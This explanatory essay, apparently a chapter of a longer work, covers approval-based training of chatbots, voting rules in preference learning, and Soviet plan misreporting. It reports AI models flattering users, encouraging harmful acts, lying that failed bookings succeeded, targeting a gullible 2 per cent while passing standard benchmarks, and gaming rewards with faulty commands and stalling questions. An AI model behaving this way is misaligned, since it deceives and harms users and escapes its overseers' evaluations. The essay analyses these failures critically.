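ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

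OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This seemed reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

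Such changes can look harmless one at a time. Suppose the overall reward is a weighted average of two signals. The main signal scores a candid answer 0.70 and a flattering one 0.50, while a signal based on users' clicks scores them 0.40 and 0.80.

| Weight on clicks | Reward for the candid answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.62 |

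If two separate changes each add 20 percentage points to the weight on clicks, a developer who tests them one at a time will find that training still favours candour, but with both changes it favours flattery.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required before a release measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives an update to a small group and compares their reactions with those of other users. This was weak evidence of quality because the test relied partly on the same kind of clicks that the update had trained the model to attract.

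The best warning came from expert testers who talk to each new model before its release. Some said the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday, 27 April, something was clearly wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

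OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give its testers' judgment more weight, and hold back a model over problems such as deception even when users' ratings looked good. It also said it would sometimes let volunteers try a version early. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let users choose among several personalities and to explore "broader, democratic feedback". Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target, but it takes longer to measure, and someone who has come to depend on flattery may stay satisfied for a long time.

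OpenAI wrote both accounts, and in the longer one it describes its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version that lacked only the new signal. The clicks likely contributed to the problem, but it is uncertain how much.

### Learning which users to mislead

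A model can also learn to treat a few people differently, which is harder to notice than flattering everyone. The year before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They repeatedly collected ratings and trained the model to give more answers like the ones users had liked.

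The experiments covered four situations. In one, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and liked answers that encouraged them. In another, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and users disliked hearing about the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the therapy users and to tell the booking users that their bookings had succeeded. In the other two situations, it learned to agree with extreme political views and to leave out the drawbacks of harmful actions that users were considering.

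All the users in these first tests rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Descriptions of the susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the others were independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to advise everyone else properly.

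Arithmetic shows why so few users are enough. Suppose that, of 1,000 users, 20 approve only of encouragement and 980 only of sound advice.

| What the model does | Users who approve |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 20 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 980 |
| Encourages the 20 and advises the 980 | 1,000 |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the ratings, so training discourages it. But if anything in the conversation reveals which users are among the 20, training slightly rewards the model for singling them out. A developer who looked only at the average would see approval rise from 98 to 100 per cent and think the model had improved.

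Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. The model that had learned to target 2 per cent of users scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks as it had before training. Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing in safety training data. Even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the total, it did little good, though it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking experiment, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

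The users were simulated, and the researchers had told them what to like. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to find a susceptible minority if there is one, but not how many real users would reward such behaviour. The models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and are now outdated, but a more capable model should be better at recognising susceptible users.

Evidence from real users is milder. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live trial in which a developer trained a chatbot to attract "Love" reactions and tested three versions, each on at least a million messages. Versions trained with more weight on these reactions received more of them, especially in role-play, companionship and conversations about relationships. The version with the most weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because warm goodbyes attract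 "Love" reactions. The trial did not reproduce the targeting that Williams and colleagues had found, but a count of reactions would not reveal harm to a small minority of users.

### Sycophancy in 2026

More than a year after the GPT-4o incident, chatbots were still sycophantic. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, by Klem and Peters (November 2026), reports tests of four models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Klem and Peters counted how often a model validated users whom the forum had judged in the wrong, softened its criticism of them, or accepted their account of events. They also gave the models both sides of other conflicts and counted how often a model told both people that they were not at fault.

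Earlier studies had mostly tested models through the interfaces that programmers use, so Klem and Peters compared these with the consumer apps.

| | Sycophantic responses in the consumer app | Through the programmers' interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the apps ordinary users see than in tests through the programmers' interface. DeepSeek was the exception, mainly because it told both sides of a quarrel they were right in 82.3 per cent of cases through that interface but only 43 per cent in the app. The study can't explain these differences, though consumer apps often add instructions to be warm and supportive. The overall rates shouldn't be read as the share of answers that were wrong, because they include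 answers that were merely tactful, which are much easier to defend than telling both sides they are right.

Some kinds of sycophancy have declined. In long conversations with ChatGPT, the average intensity of overt praise fell from 1.66 out of 3 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5, according to results cited by Klem and Peters. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that sycophancy became less common across three generations of Google's Gemini models, but was more closely associated with untruthful answers when it did occur. The models were much more sycophantic in response to requests for flattery than to unethical proposals. Adding a simple safeguard cut the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16, so developers can reduce the problem considerably without retraining.

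They may have little incentive to do so if they judge their models by users' ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one model. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement but remain respectful, the ordinary version had no special instructions, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 81.9 per cent of the time, the ordinary one 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7 per cent.

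Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, the objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary one. People also found the objective version less respectful. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the ordinary one, so users seem to have penalised disagreement more than they rewarded extra flattery.

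Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks, and the objective version may have lost points for its tone, so their results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. But a developer who trained on these satisfaction ratings would still move the model away from the more accurate version.

### From rigging the meter to moving the audience

In Chile, the audience learned to manipulate the meter. A model trained on approval can also learn to manipulate its audience, and the reading may then accurately reflect an opinion that the model has changed.

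Politicians do this too. A minister who watched Beer's needle for a year would learn which phrases made it rise. But he would give one speech to the whole country and see only one total. He couldn't privately make a different promise to the most gullible 2 per cent, and if he contradicted himself, journalists could quote his earlier words. A chatbot has millions of separate conversations and may remember what each user has told it. Training can connect each answer with the reaction of the user who received it, and hardly anyone besides that user sees both the answer and the reaction.

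Users' clicks are also riskier than the judgments of hired raters because users reveal their worries and opinions in the conversation. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Developers can't remove the risk simply by hiding what users reveal from the model, because the same information lets it give better personal advice.

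Beer's "teaching machine" needed a government that had decided what people should want, but training on approval needs no such plan.

Experiments suggest that sycophantic answers can change people's views. According to Naveed and Fain, Cheng and colleagues found that such answers made people in personal conflicts more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Another study found that sycophantic political conversations left people with more extreme and more certain views. Naveed and Fain's participants, however, changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, in roughly 37 per cent of discussions. These conversations were short and covered fairly mild subjects, so they can't show what happens to someone who talks to a flattering chatbot every day for a year.

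### The case for live approval

Developers still have good reasons to keep collecting live approval. Users provide it for free, and because they come with real problems, they can tell whether an answer helped them. Hired raters cost money and may not care about the questions they judge.

Live approval is also a fast signal. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding assistant, trains its model on users' interactions and can produce a new version every five hours. After this training, users kept the model's changes to their code 2.28 per cent more often and expressed dissatisfaction in follow-up messages 3.13 per cent less often, according to a summary on daily.dev. These gains are modest, but a programmer's decision to keep code is better evidence of quality than a click, because bad code tends to cause trouble later. Even so, the model sometimes cheated by issuing faulty commands to avoid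 a bad score, or by asking unnecessary questions to put off making changes.

The strongest argument for live approval is Beer's, that people can object to something nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI had tests for mathematics, coding, safety and much else, but no release test for flattery. Once the update reached all of ChatGPT's users, their feedback and the company's monitoring revealed the flattery within days.

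People's comments were more useful than their ratings. In the A/B test, the ratings had favoured the new version, while comments could explain what was wrong with it. Beer wanted a dial that anyone could use without explaining themselves, which helps people who are frightened or not good with words. But a click doesn't show what the user objected to, so somebody still has to read the conversation to find out.

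## Combining judgments that conflict

Users' complaints contradict each other. One user wants blunter answers and another wants gentler ones, but both may be using the same model, so the developer needs a rule for combining their preferences. Beer also needed a rule for combining the separate indices he planned to give each level of management in Chile.

### New indices for each level

Production happens only in plants, so senior managers relied largely on condensed figures. Beer wrote that a foreman can see that Charlie is being lazy, but the president of the corporation looks out of a skyscraper window and sees only clouds. He complained that accountants had essentially two ways of condensing figures for senior managers, "totals and averages", and that heavy averaging often hides whatever is interesting.

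He planned to begin with a model of each level. Engineers had drawn a flow chart of each mill, and for the textile sector, for example, they would draw one showing how the mills supply one another. This chart would determine which figures the sector's managers needed and how to calculate them from the plants' figures. Suppose a spinning mill is running at 0.60 and a weaving mill at 0.90. If the mills are independent, the average of 0.75 is a fair summary. But if the weaving mill depends on the spinning mill's yarn, it will probably slow down soon, so the lower figure is a better guide to the sector.

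Beer called the plants' indices atoms and the combined ones molecules. Each firm would agree with the level above on which combined indices to send, and would normally keep its other figures to itself. This was also meant to protect the firm's independence.

The team never found a systematic way to make different molecules from the same atoms. Juan Bulnes sketched a solution structured like a tree, but Beer suspected that industry might not branch so neatly. A cement works, for instance, may supply half the sectors in the country. Beer spent much of September 1972 on a paper about such problems.

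### Sixty against forty

Choosing weights is a technical matter when the figures describe machines, but when they describe what people want, the weights decide whose wishes prevail. Suppose a developer has to choose between two styles of answer, A and B. Most users slightly prefer A, but a large minority strongly prefers B.

| | Users who prefer it | Gain for each of them | Average gain over all users |
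|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | 5 | 2.0 |

If every user picks a favourite, A wins by 60 to 40, and a reward model trained on the pooled choices will score A higher. But B would do more than three times as much good on average, assuming a unit of gain means the same for everybody, which nobody can measure directly.

Real raters are less consistent, and this can help the minority. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people who would gain only 1 unit from A choose it 73 per cent of the time, while those who would gain 5 from B choose B 99 per cent of the time. A then wins only 44 per cent of the comparisons, and B gets the higher score. If raters took more care, and the first group chose A 88 per cent of the time, A would win 53 per cent of the comparisons and again score higher. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*,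 point out that it is impossible to infer how strongly people feel from perfectly reliable choices.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Preference training therefore combines votes, even if the developer never thinks of it as an election. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that it ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so real training only approximates the rule.

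In an election with three candidates, the Borda count gives each candidate 2 points for every first place and 1 for every second. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, use 23 imaginary voters to show how much the rule matters:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
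| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three reasonable voting methods elect three different candidates from the same ballots. Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant run-off eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those votes, so C goes out first and A beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses head-to-head contests, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It breaks this circle by ignoring the narrowest result, A's win over B, so B wins.

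C wins the Borda count despite having the fewest first places, because only four voters put it last. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the rule favours broadly acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others hate. This suits a chatbot that has to serve everyone, but critics complain that the rule rewards bland answers.

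Near-copies of an answer can also change which answer wins. Suppose again that 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B. The developer adds B2, a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse, and tests every pair equally often. A still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against B2, which averages 70 per cent. B therefore overtakes A, although nobody has changed their mind. Language models produce many such paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody still has to define how close two answers are.

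Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of who might lose. A company trains a college-advice chatbot on the choices of its customers, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This saves most users a few seconds of reading, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

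The researchers propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, since a wide range suggests that raters disagreed or were judging different things. They tested this on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of judgments scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. With a model that predicted ranges, using the low end of each range as the score reduced this to 13 per cent, and the model was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. Using the low end gives a dissatisfied minority something close to a veto, which makes more sense for dangerous answers than for matters of taste.

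### How much comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far such methods can fall short of the best average benefit. Their measure, called distortion, is the highest average benefit a developer could achieve with full knowledge of people's preferences, divided by the average benefit the method achieves in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the possible benefit.

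Suppose each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and let η stand for how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) × (1 + e<sup>−η</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−η</sup>).

Gölz and colleagues also proved that the Borda count's distortion is never more than D².

| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda count |
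|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The minimum comes from cases in which a small group cares a great deal. Suppose η = 5 and a fifth of the population values one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer, but the majority, which hardly cares, rejects it only 62 per cent of the time. Together they split almost exactly 50–50 on every pair of answers. The special answer is worth 0.20 on average and each of the others 0.08, but with one comparison from each person, no method can identify the special answer.

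A rule called maximal lotteries does achieve the minimum. It chooses probabilities instead of a single winner, so that no other answer or mixture would beat the result on average. For the 23 voters, it would pick B with a probability of 7/11, A with 3/11 and C with 1/11. Developers can apply the same idea in training by making a model compete against versions of itself for raters' preference, a method called Nash learning from human feedback. A chatbot trained this way might give different answers to the same controversial question on different days. Conitzer and colleagues think this variety could be fairer than always leaving out the same considerations.

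RLHF can do much worse than the table shows when the developer limits how far the model may drift from its starting point. Suppose most people want an answer that the starting model almost never writes, so the limit stops the trained model from giving it. That leaves a second answer that most people find passable and a third that a tiny minority loves. If raters mainly compare both with the popular answer, both nearly always lose, but the third may win slightly more often because of its few admirers. RLHF then favours the third, although almost everyone would have preferred the second. In such cases RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η, while Nash learning keeps the same guarantee as before.

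These worst cases don't show how much benefit a typical chatbot loses. To construct this one, Gölz and colleagues had raters compare a mix of answers very different from the mix the model would write. They could not say whether RLHF does as badly when the two mixes match.

Collecting a little more information from each person can help more than changing the rule for combining their judgments. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split between two passionate camps. Asking people to pick the best of three answers also helps. Timing their choices may help too, since people tend to decide faster when they care more.

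### Notes that both sides find helpful

The social network X uses a rule that openly looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. When the company, then called Twitter, began the pilot in January 2021, a note needed "helpful" ratings from 84 per cent of its raters. An organised group could exploit that rule. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement that they developed at Twitter. It predicts each rating with the formula

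r̂<sub>un</sub> = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> · f<sub>n</sub>

Here r̂<sub>un</sub> is the rating the software expects rater u to give note n, on a scale where 1 means helpful and 0 unhelpful. The other terms are:

- μ, the general tendency to call notes helpful
- i<sub>u</sub>, how lenient this rater is
- i<sub>n</sub>, how helpful the note is after the other terms have explained what they can
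- f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub>, the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The software infers the viewpoints by finding the values that best reproduce past ratings, so nobody has to label raters as left-wing or right-wing. The fitting process penalises large values of i<sub>u</sub> and i<sub>n</sub> five times as heavily as large viewpoint values, so the software attributes a rating to shared opinions where it can. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), X shows a note if i<sub>n</sub> reaches 0.40 and labels it unhelpful if i<sub>n</sub> is −0.08 or below.

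In this invented example, μ is 0.30, all raters are equally lenient, and each has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. The example leaves out the penalties for simplicity.

| | Raters at +1 who found it helpful | Raters at −1 who found it helpful | Helpful overall | f<sub>n</sub> | i<sub>n</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 171 of 180 (95%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 86% | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Note 2 | 75 of 100 (75%) | 75 of 100 (75%) | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |

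The old rule would have shown the first note and hidden the second. The new rule shows the second and hides the first, because a shared viewpoint explains most of the first note's support. Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes chosen this way were significantly less likely to share the posts.

The system still has gaps. As of September 2026, X placed everyone on a single dimension of viewpoint, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), so the software couldn't separately account for disagreement that had other causes. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that once the model has accounted for ideology, a careless rater has as much influence as a careful one. They propose weighting raters by quality. Critics also said that notes appeared too slowly, and in November 2025 X responded by announcing a trial of a new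 scoring method, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews content decisions at Meta.

The same approach works for other kinds of text. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project that used it to look for statements that both Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders supported. An AI developer could reward answers for their i<sub>n</sub> instead of their overall popularity.

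### Principles from a public vote

With Constitutional AI, the public can vote on written principles instead of on thousands of separate answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers selected statements with wide support, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result.

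Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and it can rank statements by how much agreement they get across groups. One way is to multiply the groups' approval rates. A statement supported by 90 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other scores 0.18, while one supported by 60 per cent of each group scores 0.36.

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, compared a model trained on principles the public had voted on with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. The two documents shared about half their ideas, but the public's version placed more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The public's model showed less bias across nine social categories and did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. Involving the public therefore did not obviously make the model worse,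 though tests like these can't show whether the people who voted would recognise their principles in its answers.

The public may not have recognised all of the principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet checked how far models trained on written principles follow each one. In its tests, models obeyed prohibitions better than positive instructions, and the public had written more positive instructions than prohibitions.

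*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers the experiment a step towards more democratic AI but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. Looking for agreement across groups partly addresses this objection, because a large group can't simply outvote a small one. But people who are too few, or who vote too differently from one another, may never form a group of their own.

### Statements drafted for a group

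Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which uses language models to write a statement that a divided group could endorse. Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One model drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select one. The members then criticise the statement, and the system revises it.

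The study involved 5,734 people in Britain, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, and that the revised statements took account of dissenting opinions. The lead is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system doesn't inform people about the subject, so a group could agree on a statement that rests on a shared mistake.

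*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes another study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, especially if they already distrusted AI. A group that agreed easily might therefore consist largely of people who liked the technology. Taking part is also slow, because members have to read drafts and write criticisms. *Habermolt* (2026) explores saving time by handing this work to AI representatives, but the outcome would depend on how accurately each one represented its person's views.

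Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought discussion should aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may interfere with people's freedom to work out their own positions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the aim more modestly. It defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it, and treats it as a starting point for negotiation. On this view, the statement should not serve as the group's final decision.

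### Complaints that don't win agreement

A rule that rewards agreement can hide a justified complaint, especially when the complaint is about the other side. Suppose a note accurately corrects a rumour that is popular among raters at −1. If 95 per cent of raters at +1 find the note helpful but only 35 per cent of those at −1 do, its i<sub>n</sub> in the example above would be 0.65 − 0.30, or 0.35. X would not show the note, so people who believe the rumour could keep the correction hidden by rating it unhelpful.

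Averaging can have the same effect. Suppose 95 per cent of a travel assistant's users slightly prefer short directions and would gain 0.2 each from them. The other 5 per cent use wheelchairs and would gain 3 each from longer directions that say which stations have lifts. The short directions have the higher average gain, 0.19 against 0.15, even if the developer has measured everyone's gain perfectly. If the wheelchair users would gain 5 each, the average would favour the longer directions, but nobody can measure gains precisely enough to rely on the difference between 3 and 5.

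A developer could also compare answers by multiplying their values to different users. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying the values for the two halves gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so this standard favours the more equal result.

The wheelchair users might do better in a vote on principles. Most people would probably support a rule that directions should mention lifts, even if they would skip that part themselves. The Habermas Machine gives a minority a chance to explain its problem before the group settles on a statement. But neither method helps when the majority understands the complaint and rejects it.

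The developer does not always have to choose a single winner. Conitzer and colleagues suggest picking several answers that together represent the voters and listing them in one reply. For the 60–40 split, a reply that offered both styles could satisfy almost everyone, but it would be longer.

### Separate answers for separate groups

The developer could also give each group the answer it prefers. If half the users want only A and half want only B, any single answer satisfies half of them, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can satisfy everyone. However, people belong to several groups at once. A user may be elderly, religious and a nurse, and training a separate model for every combination would leave too few ratings for each.

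Brodkey and colleagues devised a method that trains one model for many overlapping groups, using one comparison from each person. In theory, it gives every group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, an easy case because one person's coffee doesn't affect anyone else. In the worst-off group, average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

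Many of a chatbot's answers affect other people. A landlord and a tenant can each have an assistant that writes in the style they like. But if the landlord's assistant is willing to invent a legal threat, the tenant suffers the consequences, so the two still need a common rule about what an assistant may do. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily and even conflict with each other, and that a national government may need a single system for all its citizens.

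### The case for choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, to settle such questions. They expect this to be fairer and to give more people a reason to accept the result. They also think it would make feedback about facts more accurate, since a diverse group is less likely to miss something important.

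They propose two main changes to RLHF. In the first, several people rank the same answers, and the developer deliberately chooses a voting rule to combine their rankings before the reward model learns from them. In the second, a model learns to predict how people with different backgrounds would rate an answer. The developer then simulates a representative population and combines its predicted ratings. This could correct for unrepresentative raters if the predictions are accurate for people who seldom took part.

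An obvious objection is that social choice theory's most famous result is negative. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He required that the group rank A above B whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of A and B depend only on how individuals rank those two. He proved that the only rule that always meets both conditions is to let one person decide everything. Conitzer and colleagues reply that other rules become available once we relax the second condition. This is a fair answer, but it leaves open which one a developer should choose, and among the 23 voters the choice of rule was enough to decide the winner.

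Halpern and colleagues support the use of social choice theory but show that its guarantees may not hold after training. A reward model has to generalise from the few answers that raters see, and in doing so it can violate even the simplest guarantee of a voting rule. In some cases every rater prefers one answer to another, but a simple reward model scores the second higher because it has adjusted its scores to fit other comparisons. Developers would therefore have to test the finished model as well as the voting rule.

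Voting also does little to correct for ignorance, since a fairer count won't reveal a fault that most raters missed. Conitzer and colleagues are open to giving experienced raters more weight, though this departs from the democratic principle of counting everyone equally. Somebody would then have to decide who is experienced, and on which questions. A programmer's opinion should probably count for more on whether code works, but not on how a chatbot should talk to someone who is grieving.

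## When the reporter gains from a false report

Voting rules and averages rely on what people report, and people sometimes gain by reporting something false. Soviet factory managers could gain this way for decades because their bonuses depended on figures they supplied themselves. In the 1970s, planners tried a formula meant to reward honest reports. People who rate AI models can also gain from misreporting if they want to change the model or finish sooner.

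### Hidden capacity and invented output

Every Soviet factory had an output target in the state plan. A director who missed a month's target by one percentage point lost a bonus usually worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary. Mark Harrison's *Forging Success* (2010) takes these figures from Joseph Berliner's 1957 study of Soviet managers. A director at 99 per cent of the target therefore had a strong reason to produce the last 1 per cent or report it falsely. A director who could reach 115 per cent had a reason to stop well short of that, because planners used each year's output as a starting point for the next year's target. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

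Managers lied about how much their factories could make while the ministry was setting targets, giving figures that were too low. If output later fell short of the target, they overstated their output.

A textile factory near Vladimir, for example, met its plan using equipment it was not supposed to have. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan planted land it had not declared, which made its yields look higher. Managers hid resources out of caution as well as greed. Supplies often failed to arrive, and the authorities could raise a target without warning, so a manager with nothing in reserve might miss the plan through no fault of their own.

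Russians called invented output *pripiski*, or "add-ons". In August 1943, a tank factory in Cheliabinsk told Moscow that it had met its monthly plan, but it did not finish August's work until 15 September. It reported completing 100.3 per cent of September's plan, although 44 per cent was still unfinished at the end of the month, and it caught up on 15 October. Local party officials knew and helped to cover up the shortfall. The scheme probably came to light because the factory won third prize in a national competition and its workers, who knew the truth, began to grumble.

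A report of 100.3 per cent of the plan was close to ideal, since 90 would have cost the director the bonus and 115 would have encouraged planners to set a harder target. Directors who inflated low output and those who hid high output both moved the reported figure towards the plan, so factories looked steadier to Moscow than they were.

The size of the typical lie is hard to estimate. Harrison examined records of a wave of trials in 1946–47 and of 88 party investigations from 1943 to 1962. Where the records gave a percentage, the invented output averaged 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the investigations. But these were only the cases that were discovered, and officials may have selected the serious ones. Émigrés told earlier researchers that small deceptions were routine and large ones were dangerous.

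The economist Alec Nove argued in 1956 that such lies need not distort the growth figures. If every factory overstates its output by 5 per cent every year, true output of 100 and then 110 is reported as 105 and 115.5, and both series grow by 10 per cent. This "law of equal cheating" fails if people cheat more in some years than in others. Harrison found the sharpest peak in cheating in 1960, during Nikita Khrushchev's campaign to catch up with American meat consumption. The party chief of Riazan province had promised enormous increases, and officials there counted some deliveries more than once and others before they had happened. The party chief shot himself when the scandal broke. In this case, at least, the figures became less reliable when the government was pressing hardest for results.

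### A bonus for an honest forecast

An obvious remedy is to abolish targets and pay managers for what they produce. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, explained why planners could not simply do this. They needed to know in advance roughly what each factory would make, because a shortage of one part can stop several other factories, while an unexpected surplus may be almost worthless. The scheme he analysed, which the Soviet government introduced in 1971, therefore paid managers for accurate forecasts as well as for output. It had three stages:

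1. The planners assign a tentative target and a bonus for meeting it.
2. The manager proposes a target. The planned bonus rises by *b* for each unit above the tentative target and falls by *b* for each unit below it.
3. At the end of the period, the planners count the output. Each unit above the manager's proposal adds *e* to the bonus, and each unit short of it takes away *s*.

The scheme works if *e* is smaller than *b* and *b* is smaller than *s*. Suppose *e* is 0.2, *b* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.6. The planners assign a target of 100, and the manager knows that the factory will make 110.

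| Target the manager proposes | Change in bonus for the proposal | Change in bonus for the result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| 110 | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| 120 | +8 | −6 | 2 |
| 130 | +12 | −12 | 0 |

The factory earns the most by telling the truth. Below 110, raising the proposal by one unit earns the factory 0.4 and gives up only the 0.2 it would have earned for exceeding the proposal. Above 110, another unit still earns 0.4 but loses the factory 0.6 when it falls short.

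Managers can seldom predict their output exactly. Weitzman showed that a manager who wants the highest average bonus should choose a target that the factory will meet with probability (*s* − *b*)/(*s* − *e*). With the rates above, this is 50 per cent. If the planners raise the fine from 0.6 to 1.0, it rises to 75 per cent, so the manager proposes a lower, safer target. The higher fine would suit a part that many other factories need. Weitzman thought *b* should reflect the value of a unit promised in advance, *e* the value of an unexpected one, and *s* the damage from an unexpected shortage. He found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates. Their guidelines only required *s* to be at least 30 per cent above *b*, and *e* at least 30 per cent below it.

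### How the ratchet undoes the scheme

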